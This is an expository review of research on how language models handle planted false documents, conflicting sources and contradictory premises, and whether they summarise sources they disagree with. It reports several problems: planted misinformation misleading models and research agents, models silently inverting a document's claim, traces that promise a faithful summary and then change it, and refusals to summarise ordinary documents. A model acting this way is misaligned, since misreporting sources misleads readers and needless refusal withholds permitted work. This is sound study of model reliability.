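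| Model | Followed the document when it came alone | Followed it after giving its own answer | Followed it when told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

When told to use only the document, every model followed it essentially every time. How the experimenter set up the conflict also mattered. When the user only reminded GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer in the same message as the false sentence, the model still followed the document 98.2% of the time, so an experiment that relied on such reminders would have shown almost no resistance.

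When the document came alone, most models followed it about as often on well-known facts as on obscure ones, as predicted. The difference was clear once the model had given its own answer. Claude then followed the document on 95.3% of the obscure questions and 71.7% of the well-known ones, and Llama on 84.6% and 53.8%. Gemini's rates barely differed (96.0% and 94.5%). The paper's discussion of safety gives GPT-5.5's rate on well-known facts as 94.6%, but the results list 94.6% for obscure facts and 71.0% for well-known ones.

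DeepSeek does not fit the account well, because it followed the false sentence more often when told to use its own knowledge than after giving its own answer. The comparison is rough, since the two tests used different numbers of questions and a quarter of DeepSeek's responses in the second test matched neither answer. It still counts against Jeripity Venkata's claim that the instruction is the most powerful influence in the study.

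Jeripity Venkata did not test the prediction about document quality, but based it on the contrast between the two early studies. That contrast is weak evidence because the studies used very different models. The paper also attributes a 47% rate of sticking to memory to Longpre and colleagues, although their results varied considerably with model size and dataset. Xie and colleagues' study provides better support because the same models reacted differently to edited and fluent passages. In all 31 models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested, replacing a bare false sentence with a fluent passage also made the false answer more common, by a median of 19 points. But the models in Jeripity Venkata's own tests accepted a single unsupported sentence nearly every time, so an elaborate passage is not necessary.

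According to this account, a large number of passages also overrides the model's memory. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) supports this only in part. Reliance on memory was still 2–15% when the experimenters altered every passage, and the model favoured the original answer when they altered only some. Agreement among the passages seems to matter as well as their number.

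### Which facts models give up most readily

Models generally give up obscure facts more easily than famous ones. This may be because a weakly learned fact is easier to displace, or because the model never learned the fact. Jeripity Venkata's main analysis does not separate these explanations, and the five models answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly without a document. In the version with the reminder, Llama followed the false sentence on 83.0% of the questions it had originally got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right. This pattern is sensible because a model should rely more on the supplied text for subjects where its memory is less reliable.

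The pattern does not hold for every model. Fouilhé and colleagues asked models for national capitals after a false statement and compared the results with how often each country's name appears in ordinary text. Of the 31 models, 17 gave the remembered capital clearly more often for frequently mentioned countries. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, showed essentially no relationship. The researchers suggest that a model trained on enough text may store even rare facts firmly, or that their word counts may be a poor guide to the text this model was trained on.

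Larger models relied on memory more often, as Longpre and colleagues had found in 2021. This is partly because larger models store more facts. The later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant had different effects across model families. It reduced reliance on memory by an average of 13 points in Qwen3 and raised it by 21 points in Ministral-3 Instruct.

Augenstein reports that a misleading document shifts models more easily on facts that never change than on those that change often, and that how often a fact changes predicted resistance better than popularity did. So models are hardest to update on the subjects where updates matter most. Jeripity Venkata looked for a similar effect by counting edits to each subject's Wikidata entry and found none. The two results are compatible because nearly all of the 450 questions concern stable facts, such as who directed a film, and people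 may edit an entry for reasons unrelated to the fact in question.

The wording of the question can hide all of these patterns. After the same false statement, Qwen3-14B gave the remembered capital 0% of the time when the prompt had a question-and-answer format and 95% of the time when it began "Of course, the capital of". A single prompt therefore cannot establish whether a model relies on its memory or its context.

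### What planted conflicts can and cannot show

In these experiments, the experimenter knows which statement is false and can change one thing at a time, such as the order of two passages or the instruction before them. The experimenter can then attribute any change in the answer to that alteration, which is hard to do with documents from a real search.

But the planted text can be stranger than anything a search would return. Jeripity Venkata drew the false answers at random from other answers of the same kind, and one named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. A model may reject that answer only because the dates are impossible. Augenstein, who also gave the earlier warning about synthetic datasets, reports that no single feature of a real document predicts when a model will fail to use it.

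The size of an effect also depends on the task and on which judge measures it. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) tested models on turning structured data, some true and some deliberately false, into prose. The main LLM judge rated the results from false data only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale, while another judge found a gap three to four times larger, which is still small. However, the researchers chose Czech and Slovak topics because models were less likely to know them, so the false data may have contradicted little that the models remembered.

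An experiment in which the supplied text is always true or always false cannot show whether a model can distinguish reliable text from unreliable text. In TRACK, every supplied fact is meant to be true, so a model that accepts all supplied text has an advantage. The same model would accept every falsehood in Jeripity Venkata's tests. To measure judgement, an experiment would need to mix true corrections with planted errors and include some clue to their reliability, such as each source's past record.

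## Experiments with contradictory documents and contradictory premises

A search usually returns several documents, which can contradict each other regardless of what the model remembers. The model then has to work out how many correct answers the question has and which documents to ignore. Some researchers test this with passages from the web. Others use short lists of facts and rules that cannot all be true, so that only the logic matters.

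### RAMDocs: several kinds of conflict in one question

Earlier datasets usually tested one kind of conflict at a time. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, combined ambiguity, misinformation and irrelevant text in a dataset called RAMDocs. It has 500 questions about names that more than one person or thing shares. For example, Michael Jordan the basketball player was born in 1963 and Michael I. Jordan the professor in 1956, so a question about Michael Jordan's year of birth has two correct answers. For each question, the researchers assembled a random mixture of documents:

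- One to three correct answers, each with one to three supporting documents.
- Up to two documents containing misinformation. The researchers made these by replacing the correct answer in a real passage with a plausible wrong one, such as 1998.
- Up to two noisy documents, which are irrelevant or of poor quality.

The average question has 2.2 correct answers and 5.5 documents. A response passes only if it includes every correct answer and none of the planted wrong ones, so "1963" and "1963, 1956 or 1998" both fail. The table shows the percentage of questions with a passing response.

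| Method | Llama-3.3 70B | Qwen-2.5 72B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 5.8 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| All documents in one prompt | 32.6 | 20.6 | 25.0 |
| Astute RAG | 31.8 | 20.8 | 13.0 |
| Debate between agents | 34.4 | 26.4 | 28.0 |

The best result without the researchers' debate method was 32.6%, from giving Llama all the documents. Astute RAG, an earlier remedy, has the model write out what it learned in training, groups this text and the documents into clusters whose contents agree, and answers from the most reliable cluster. This suits questions with one right answer. It raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 21.0% to 34.0% on a separate misinformation test, but lowered its score from 51.5% to 15.0% on a test of ambiguous questions, presumably because choosing one cluster discards the other correct answers.

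The debate method keeps the documents apart at first:

1. Each document goes to a separate copy of the model, called an agent, which answers the question from that document alone.
2. An aggregator reads all the agents' answers and writes a combined answer with an explanation.
3. Each agent reads the combined answer and explanation, looks at its own document again, and keeps or changes its answer.
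4. The aggregator combines the answers again. The process stops when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds.

In the Michael Jordan example, the agents with the two correct years can both keep their answers once the aggregator points out that the answers are about different people. The agent that answered 1998 has to defend a year that conflicts with the correct one for the same basketball player.

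The improvement over a single prompt was small for Llama (1.8 points, or nine questions) and larger for Qwen (5.8 points). Most of the benefit on RAMDocs may come from reading the documents separately and combining the results, because further debate changed little. Llama's accuracy rose only from 67.4% to 68.6% over three rounds. The method also requires many more model calls. With an average of 5.5 documents, three full rounds take about 17 calls to the agents and three to the aggregator, compared with one call for the ordinary method.

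### Unequal support and repeated falsehoods

Wang and colleagues then varied the number of documents supporting each answer. They took 200 questions with two correct answers and no misinformation, kept one document for the first answer, and raised the number for the second from one to three. Llama's score with a single prompt fell by up to 8%, as the model more often left out the answer with less support. This omission is clearly a mistake, since a professor's year of birth is still correct when more web pages mention a basketball player with the same name. The debate method's score fell less.

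In another test, each of the two correct answers had one supporting document, and the researchers added one to three documents supporting a false answer. The scores for the single prompt and Astute RAG both fell by 46%. The debate method's score fell too, but remained the highest.

These falls are harder to interpret. Suppose one document gives 1963 for the basketball player and three give 1998. Suppose also that the sources are independent, that each is right 80% of the time, and that only those two years are possible. The odds are then 16 to 1 in favour of 1998. A reader could still choose 1963 by remembering the right year or spotting something odd in the altered passages, but the documents favour the wrong answer. The test therefore penalises a model for weighing the evidence provided reasonably.

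Later methods have made modest gains on conflicts that researchers did not plant. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested several methods with GPT-4o-mini on 100 questions with conflicting web pages. The model answered 48% correctly with ordinary retrieval, 50% with Astute RAG, and 59% with the paper's own method.

### ContextConflict: accuracy on six types of conflict

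*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* tested seven models on its dataset, ContextConflict, whose 5,781 items cover the six types of conflict described earlier. The table shows the accuracy of six of the models on the three types that have a single correct answer.

| Model | Inferential | Misinformation | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.6% | 61.5% | 68.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.3% | 54.6% | 61.9% |
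| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.4% | 38.6% | 65.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 44.1% | 51.4% | 64.5% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 38.4% | 46.0% | 49.7% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 24.8% | 27.5% | 19.5% |

Every model got fewer than half of the inferential items right, and the four strongest scored within two points of each other. The researchers conclude that the models all struggle to reason over several steps when evidence conflicts. The labels may also have lowered scores. On items like the earlier one about the choral conductor, a model that finds the evidence merely insufficient has no suitable label, because "uncertain" covers only conflicting conclusions. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may score higher.

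The misinformation items raise the same difficulty as RAMDocs. In one, the question is whether activating an enzyme called AMPK reduces lung scarring in mice. The evidence is one real finding that it does and two invented statements, written in the same scientific style, that it does not. The correct answer is "yes", although most of the evidence supports "no".

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the second-lowest accuracy of the seven models on misinformation, but the highest share of statements supported by the supplied evidence (89.9%). Source faithfulness and truth can diverge this far because a response that repeats an invented finding from the evidence counts as supported.

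### How ContextConflict measures balance

For the other three types, which call for a balanced summary, the researchers estimate each document's contribution with a second, small language model as a scorer. They give it different sets of the documents and record how probable the response is each time. Let v(S) be the average log-probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in the response when the scorer sees only the set S. With n documents, the contribution of document i is its Shapley value:

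φ_i = Σ [v(S with i) − v(S)] / [n × C(n − 1, |S|)]

The sum covers every set S of the other documents, including the empty set, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets of the same size. In words, the formula measures how much document i raises the probability of the response, averaged over every order in which one could add the documents. The researchers set negative contributions to zero and divide each contribution by the total to get shares. They then sort the shares from smallest (p₁) to largest (pₙ) and calculate

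Balance = Σ (2i − n − 1) p_i / (n − 1)

Despite the name, a higher score means less balance, with a maximum of 1.

In an example with two documents, A and B, v is −3.0 with neither, −1.8 with A alone, −2.4 with B alone and −1.5 with both. Adding A raises v by 1.2 if A comes first and by 0.9 if it comes second, an average of 1.05. Adding B raises v by 0.6 if B comes first and by 0.3 if it comes second, an average of 0.45. A's share is therefore 70% and B's is 30%. With two documents, the balance score is the difference between the shares, 0.40.

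On 108 responses, the measure agreed only moderately with two human annotators (kappa of 0.52 and 0.50), about as well as the annotators agreed with each other (0.52).

### The order of the documents

With Llama-3.1 8B, the first document supplied 69.0% of the total contribution on ambiguous questions, 38.4% on granularity conflicts and 35.0% on conflicts of perspective. The researchers describe the bias as strongest for ambiguity, but ambiguous questions also have fewer documents, about three on average compared with about five for granularity conflicts. Equal shares would be roughly 34% and 19%, so the first document had about twice its equal share in both cases.

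After the researchers shuffled the documents, the first document still supplied 59.0% of the answers to ambiguous questions. They conclude that reordering doesn't remove the bias. But if "first" refers to the new order, a preference for the first position would produce this result. Shuffling can't remove such a preference, although it does stop it from favoring the same document every time.

Other models favour later text. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, Llama2-7B was much more likely to give the answer from its memory when the passage supporting that answer came second. Order often matters, but whether earlier or later text has more influence depends on the model and the task.

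### Repetition and source labels

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, studied how the named source of a statement affects a model's choice. They used fictional people, organisations and products so that the models' memory could not help. Each prompt contained two small tables that differed in one value, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two values. The researchers recorded the probability of each answer without source labels, added the labels, and measured the change:

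source preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables alone)

In a test of 13 open-weight models, with the tables presented in both orders, all 13 favoured a table with a source over one marked "No source available". Eleven favoured tables from government agencies and newspapers over tables from named individuals and social media users. Newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers also had an advantage.

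Repetition could reverse these preferences. Schuster and colleagues set a table from a government agency against a claim from social media in three ways:

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in answer probability, in points |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 |
| One table naming both users as its sources | 6.2 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 |

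The first two versions contain the same evidence, two users against one agency, but only the first made the models favour social media. The third has only one user but was nearly as effective as the first. The models were therefore responding mostly to repeated text, and the number of sources had little effect. This shows double counting more clearly than a simple majority test, in which the number of sources and the amount of text rise together.

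Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the original preferences. Training worked better. The researchers trained a small Gemma model to give the same answer probabilities whether or not a table was repeated. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by 78–79%, including for source types not in the training data.

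The study measures the probability of a single answer token, so it doesn't show what the models would do if they could reason before answering. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol almost perfectly followed an instruction to count each source once. Newer models may therefore ignore repetition more reliably, although the tasks were different.

Most of the 13 models also rarely declined to choose between the two tables. Without source labels, there was no basis for choosing, so "Can't be answered" was the sensible option. When the researchers included that option, OLMo-2 32B gave it an average probability of 0.2%. Qwen2.5 32B gave it the highest average probability, 59.4%.

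### Style and form of argument

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) introduced a simple way to study persuasion, in which a model answers a yes-or-no question after reading one paragraph for each side. A paragraph's win rate is how often the model's answer agrees with it when it is paired with opposing paragraphs, with each pair shown in both orders. When models were asked directly whether a paragraph was persuasive, their replies had little correlation with the win rates. Schuster and colleagues found a closer match between how credible models rated source labels and how much they relied on those sources, but in 38 of 195 comparisons, the model relied less on the source it rated more credible. Experimenters should therefore observe which evidence a model uses rather than rely on the model's own account.

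Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, tested models on a collection of more than ten million pieces of misinformation and found that variations in style, as well as content, affected the models.

The form of an argument can also affect whether a model accepts a false claim. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, kept only questions that a model had answered correctly and on which it had not accepted a false claim stated without an argument. They then gave the model up to three arguments for the same claim, each containing a particular fallacy. On one set of questions, Llama-3.1 405B avoided the false answer 90% of the time when the arguments used red herrings, but only 19% when they used equivocation, which shifts the meaning of a word partway through. GPT-4 avoided it only 39% of the time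 when the arguments appealed to authority. The arguments also contained invented facts, which may have helped persuade the models. However, the researchers wrote all ten kinds of argument from the same pool of facts, so the differences between kinds probably come partly from their form.

*DRNOISE* (2026) tested research agents, which run many searches before writing an answer, and found that one plausible but false document could mislead them. Some agents failed even after retrieving the evidence that refuted it.

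### Logic inertia

To study contradiction without the complications of sources and style, Bao and colleagues used a small system of facts and rules. Anne is green or blue. Anyone green is cold, and so is anyone blue. Cold people are rough, rough people are young, and young people are nice. The questions are whether Anne is cold, rough, young and nice, and the answer to each is "True". The researchers then changed the system in several ways:

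| Change | BERT | Qwen2 | TinyLlama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Delete a rule that isn't needed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Delete an essential rule | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Add a contradictory fact | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rewrite the rules using several logical equivalences | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.99 |

The contradictory fact in the example is "Anne is not cold or not nice", which conflicts with the rules, since they imply that she is both cold and nice. Bao and colleagues use the term "logic inertia" for the resulting failure, in which the model continues a familiar line of deduction when the premises no longer support it. Cases in which an essential rule is deleted also support this account, though they involve no contradiction. Without the rule that young people are nice, the premises don't show that Anne is nice, so a model that still answers "True" is presumably completing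 the usual pattern.

GPT-4o gave the expected answer to 56.0% of 800 questions with contradictory premises. In a typical failure, the premises were "if A then B", "A" and "not B". GPT-4o noted the inconsistency while checking the premises, but then concluded without qualification that B must be true because A is true and A implies B.

### What the scores of zero mean

Two scoring choices make the fall from 1.00 to 0.00 look more dramatic than it is. Bao and colleagues count "False" as the correct answer to every question once the premises contain a contradiction. They also use instance-level exact match, which gives a model credit for a set of facts and rules only if it answers every question about that set correctly, so a model that answers three of four questions correctly scores the same as one that answers none.

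A program that always answered "False" would score 1.00 on the contradictory cases without reading them. A model would score 0.00 on any case with at least one "True" answer if it ignored the added fact and answered as before, or if it noticed the contradiction, set the added fact aside and reasoned correctly from the rest. The score of zero therefore shows that the models did not follow the convention, but not whether they noticed the contradiction.

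GPT-4o's 56.0% is not comparable with the zeros because it is the share of individual questions answered correctly. Each case has four questions, so its instance-level score, which requires all four answers to be correct, could be anything from 0% to 56%, depending on how its errors cluster. If the errors were independent, it would be about 10% (0.56⁴). GPT-4o also scored only 78.9% on the unaltered problems.

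Another part of the study makes the 56.0% even harder to interpret. The researchers translated a random sample of 20 contradictory cases into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Of the 42 questions in that sample, 30 had the answer "False" even without the special convention. A model that ignored the contradiction would get those 30 right and score 71%. If the GPT-4o test had a similar mix, 56.0% would be lower than the score from ignoring the contradictions, and inertia alone could not explain the errors.

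### A test with a third answer

Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, add the answer "Indeterminate" so that a contradiction is not treated as falsity. Their problems use rules such as "if X0 then X1", with random labels in place of meaningful words. In the contradiction test, a five-step chain leads from a known fact to the statement in the question, but another premise denies what the chain establishes at its second step. The model can detect the conflict only by working through the first two steps. "Indeterminate" is a reasonable answer because the conclusion follows from some consistent subsets of the premises but not from others.

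Islam and colleagues tested 16 open-weight models. All seven instruction-tuned models, which usually give short direct answers, correctly answered every problem with a consistent chain of 128 steps. On the contradictory problems, they scored between 0% and 0.3%, and usually answered "True". The nine reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5%. These results are evidence that the problem isn't confined to the older models in Bao and colleagues' main test, although the 16 models included no closed frontier models.

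The design has a similar flaw, however, because the correct answer was "True" for every consistent chain and "Indeterminate" for every contradictory one. A program that always answered "True" would produce nearly the same scores as the seven instruction-tuned models, so their perfect results on long chains don't prove that they followed the steps. Including true, false and undecidable conclusions in each test would help distinguish reasoning from a habit of answering "True".

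The prompt also has no instructions for handling conflicting premises. It requires an answer based only on the rules, and "True" is defensible in classical logic because a contradiction implies every statement. The reasoning models could use thousands of tokens to work through the problem, compared with 128 for the others, which may partly explain the gap between the two groups.

### False premises in multi-hop questions

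A question can itself contain a false premise. For example, "Where was the king of the country that won the 2022 men's World Cup born?" assumes that the winning country has a king, but the first hop leads to Argentina, which has none. The error becomes apparent only after that hop, just as the contradiction in Islam and colleagues' problems appears only partway along the chain. A model that continues mechanically will give the birthplace of a president or of some other country's king.

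Bao and colleagues cite MultiHoax, a 2025 dataset of multi-hop questions with false premises, as evidence that models perform poorly on such questions. These questions are closer to ordinary use than abstract rules are, but they require factual knowledge. A model that lacks information about Argentina's government may fail to detect a false premise about it even if its reasoning is sound.

### Explanations of logical collapse

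Logical collapse is a sharp fall in correct inference after someone adds a contradiction to the premises. Bao and colleagues attribute it to a separation between checking and deducing, so the model can detect a conflict in one step and fail to account for it in the next. The GPT-4o example fits this explanation well. They report that such cases occur "often" but give no count, so the share of failures this explains is unknown.

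In other cases, the model may never detect the contradiction. Results on premise placement support this. In Islam and colleagues' test, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered "Indeterminate" on 18 of 20 problems when the contradictory premise came last, but on only 11 of 20 when it came first. Moving a premise doesn't change the logic, so if the model had always detected the conflict and erred only in choosing a label, the position should have made little difference. Two other, larger reasoning models did better with the contradiction first, so neither position is easier for all models.

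Uncertainty about the expected answer could still plausibly explain much of the collapse. "True", "False" and "Indeterminate" are each defensible under some treatment of contradictions, and a model can't infer from the premises which treatment the experimenter chose. A simple check would be to ask the model whether the premises are consistent before asking about the conclusion. If it answers the first question correctly and the second wrongly, it has detected the contradiction but not acted on it.

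Negation is another possible cause, since a contradictory premise usually contains a "not". *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers to logically equivalent versions of 350 groups of questions. Changes involving several negations caused most of the inconsistency, while simple rephrasing caused much less. But negation probably doesn't explain the zeros in Bao and colleagues' main test, because the same three models scored 1.00 when the researchers rewrote the rules with double negations.

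There is good evidence that models show inertia, meaning that they frequently follow a chain of reasoning to its usual conclusion and leave out the premise that contradicts it. The evidence for any single cause of this behaviour is much weaker.

### Training a model to check first

Bao and colleagues' remedy trains a model to check the premises before it deduces anything. It has four stages:

1. The model learns from worked examples that begin by verifying the facts.
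2. It learns to prefer responses that stop at a contradiction over responses that carry on.
3. It learns to give similar outputs for logically equivalent versions of the same rules.
4. It generates its own answers, and a program that applies the rules mechanically rewards the correct ones.

The stages partly work against each other. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, the first two stages brought the contradiction score to 1.00, but the score on heavily rewritten rules was only 0.64. The third stage raised the rewritten-rules score to 0.99 but cut the contradiction score to 0.34, apparently because the model had learned to ignore changes that mattered as well as those that didn't. The fourth restored the contradiction score to 1.00, but the rewritten-rules score fell to 0.77. An 8-billion-parameter model reached 1.00 on both.

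The trained models also scored 1.00 on the unaltered problems, so they had not simply learned to answer "False" every time. However, every contradictory case contains an extra fact, and none of the other changes adds a harmless one, so the models may have learned to stop whenever they see an extra fact of that form. To rule out this shortcut, the researchers would need to add facts that look similar but contradict nothing.

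The results on other datasets are similarly uncertain. On a set of ordinary English sentence pairs, a small model with the full training identified 89.4% of contradictions, while a model with standard training identified 34.1%. All the pairs in that test were contradictory, so a model could score higher just by reporting contradictions more often. The paper also gives two incompatible contradiction scores, 0.972 and 0.000, for what appears to be the same comparison model, so it is hard to tell how much the special training adds to ordinary training on varied examples.

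*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) studies models that give incompatible answers to related questions about the same case. To catch these contradictions while the model is in use, a system extracts what each answer commits the model to, and a logic solver tests whether all the commitments can be true together. If they can't, the system uses the solver's counterexample to revise the answers. This raised a measure of consistency across each set of answers from 0.56 to 0.94 without reducing accuracy on individual questions.

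## Experiments on whether models report sources they disagree with

The experiments described so far asked models to work out an answer. Zahraei and colleagues instead tested whether a model's own opinion affects its summaries. They hold that a summary should report what its source says, even when the source is false. They wrote pairs of documents that match except for the central claim, which models were expected to believe in one version and reject in the other, and asked for a one-sentence summary of each.

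### How FaithConflict works

The dataset, FaithConflict, has 940 pairs in three groups:

| Group | Pairs | Confirming claim | Opposing claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: health and science misinformation, stereotypes | 386 | Infants should sleep on their backs | Infants should sleep on their stomachs |
| Capability: plain facts and mathematics | 248 | The Earth orbits the Sun | The Sun orbits the Earth |
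| Subjective: politics, history, morals, open scientific questions | 306 | Neuroscience alone cannot fully explain consciousness | Brain activity entirely produces consciousness |

The documents average 264 words, and each presents its claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. The researchers chose this authoritative style so that a model could not reject a document for looking unreliable.

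Their main measure is the FaithGap:

FaithGap = faithfulness rate on confirming documents − faithfulness rate on opposing documents

Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, faithfully summarised 99.0% of the confirming documents and 66.7% of the opposing ones, a gap of 32.3 points. Of the 940 pairs, 311 had only the confirming summary faithful and 7 had only the opposing one faithful, which gives the same gap, (311 − 7) / 940 = 32.3%.

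In some pairs, the two claims differ in more than truth. One pair contrasts the claim that people of all religions vary widely in their behaviour with the claim that Muslims are criminal and dangerous. The second claim is insulting as well as false, so a gap on such pairs combines the effects of disbelief and reluctance to repeat an insult. The pair about the Sun and the Earth is a cleaner test of disbelief.

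### Eight kinds of output and seven kinds of reasoning

An LLM judge sorted every summary into one of eight behaviours. The examples below are invented summaries of a document in which a study confirms that the Sun orbits the Earth.

| Behaviour | Example | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful report | "A large study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth." | Yes |
| Transparent disclaimer | The same sentence, then "[Note: this contradicts established astronomy.]" | Yes |
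| Hedging | "A study claims that the Sun orbits the Earth." | No |
| Editorial labelling | "A study falsely concluded that the Sun orbits the Earth." | No |
| Appended correction | "A study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth. However, the Earth orbits the Sun." | No |
| Interpretive reframing | "This is a fictional study about the Sun orbiting the Earth." | No |
| Refusal | "I can't summarise this document." | No |
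| Silent inversion | "A large study confirmed that the Earth orbits the Sun." | No |

Adding "according to the document" counts as hedging under the judge's strict wording rules, although many editors would call it proper attribution. Yet the judge's own example of a transparent disclaimer begins "The study claims", which would count as hedging without the note that follows. Five human annotators checked 100 outputs, and their majority verdict on faithful versus unfaithful matched the judge's every time. This is good evidence that the judge applied the rules as written, but it doesn't settle whether the rules correctly separate faithful outputs from unfaithful ones.

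In some runs the prompt also asked the model to reason before summarising. For three of the models, the judge sorted this reasoning into seven modes:

| Reasoning mode | Invented example from a trace |
|---|---|
| Faithful reasoning: treats the claim as the document's finding | "The main conclusion is that the Sun orbits the Earth." |
| Transparent override: rejects the claim and announces a correction | "This is wrong, so I will point that out." |
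| Silent override: never discusses whether the claim is true, but the summary changes it | "I should mention the size of the study." |
| Rationalised override: argues that the document is untrustworthy and so should not be reported as written | "This seems designed to spread misinformation." |
| Reframing cascade: decides that the document is fiction | "This must be a thought experiment." |
| Capability override: solves the problem independently and reports that answer | "From the laws of motion, the Earth goes round the Sun." |
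| Compliant reasoning, defecting output: promises a faithful summary and then changes the claim | "I will report the claim exactly as written." |

### Which models changed the source, and on what subjects

The study covered 22 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. All had a positive gap when asked directly for a summary. The gaps ranged from 3.8 points, for an early version of the 8-billion-parameter Tulu-3 without safety training, to 32.3 points, for Claude.

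The average gap was 30.7 points for safety documents, 16.8 for capability documents and −0.4 for subjective ones. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that a model overrides a source only when it holds a confident contrary belief. The near-zero gap for subjective documents supports this, but they are an imperfect control because they include the claim that the Armenian genocide is disputed and exaggerated for political purposes. Most models presumably have a firm view on that claim, and an average over 306 pairs could hide a gap on a few claims like it.

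The gap generally grew with model size. It rose from 7.2 points in the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 to 26.1 in the 70-billion version, and from 14.3 to 21.1 between the two sizes of Aya Expanse. The researchers' summary, "the better the model, the worse the faithfulness", is too broad, since GPT-4o (20.5) and DeepSeek-V3 (15.8) both had smaller gaps than the larger Llama. After only the first stage of post-training, the 70-billion-parameter Tulu-3 also had a smaller gap than the 8-billion version (4.2 against 6.3). Size seems to matter mostly in combination with post-training.

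The problem also occurs in tasks other than summarizing. The 19 open-weight checkpoints had an average safety gap of 30.6 points when asked to answer a question from the document. Claude had its largest gap, 45.4 points, when asked to extract the conclusion in the document's own words.

### The effect of reasoning first

Asking for reasoning before the summary widened the gap in 17 of the 22 checkpoints. In Llama-3.1 70B, the gap rose from 26.1 to 40.7 points. It narrowed by one to five points in the four Tulu-3 checkpoints that had completed preference training, a later stage described below.

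When Claude reasoned first, its faithfulness rate fell from 66.7% to 10.3% on opposing documents and from 99.0% to 42.4% on confirming ones. It often treated even true claims as part of a parody or a thought experiment. Because both rates fell by about the same amount, the gap between them barely changed, from 32.3 to 32.1 percentage points. The gap alone therefore can't show that a model has become less faithful to both kinds of document.

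Reasoning also changed the kind of failure. The table shows how often three models silently inverted the claim in opposing safety documents.

| Model | Direct summary | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 70B after preference training | 46.9% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 27.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 6.2% |

Llama therefore altered more documents when it reasoned first but reversed the meaning of fewer. Zahraei and colleagues say chain-of-thought prompting makes models less faithful, and by their count of failures it does for most models. But in these three, the most misleading failure became about half as common.

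### Refusals are not silent

The FaithGap treats all six unfaithful behaviours alike, although they affect a reader very differently. These are the direct-prompt results on opposing safety documents:

| Model | Faithful | Refused | Other visible change | Silently inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.0% | 46.6% | 10.1% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.4% | 1.3% | 23.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 55.7% | 0.0% | 16.8% | 27.5% |
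| Tulu-3 70B after preference training | 36.3% | 0.0% | 16.8% | 46.9% |

Refusals make up four-fifths of Claude's failures here. A reader who gets a refusal has no summary but isn't misled about the document, as they would be by a summary that silently reverses what the source states. Claude has the largest overall gap in the study, but it is by far the least likely of the four models to mislead a reader in this way. Its results are therefore poor evidence for the study's headline claim that models "silently" override their sources.

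Hedging is harder to classify. The word "claims" signals doubt, but a reader can't tell whether the doubt comes from the document or from the model.

Silent inversion almost disappeared when the researchers used real text. They asked seven models to summarise 328 health-misinformation posts from Reddit, with and without reasoning first, and found two inversions in 4,592 responses. Between 37.2% and 45.7% of the summaries written without reasoning were still unfaithful, mostly because of hedging. Reasoning first lowered the rate of unfaithful summaries in all seven models, from an average of 40.9% to 30.5%.

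Zahraei and colleagues treat these rates as a lower bound on the unfaithfulness that comes from disagreement. That doesn't follow, because the posts have no confirming versions to compare with. A model that writes "the author claims" about every Reddit post, true or false, would get a high score without disagreeing with anything.

### Where the gap appears in training

Developers turn a text predictor into an assistant in several stages. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to imitate good responses. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely than the rejected one. Some developers add a stage that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Two model families, Tulu-3 and OLMo-3, have public checkpoints from each stage:

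| Model | FaithGap after supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

DPO at least doubled the gap in every case. In Tulu-3 70B, it also raised silent inversion on safety documents from 6.2% to 46.9%, while hedging rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

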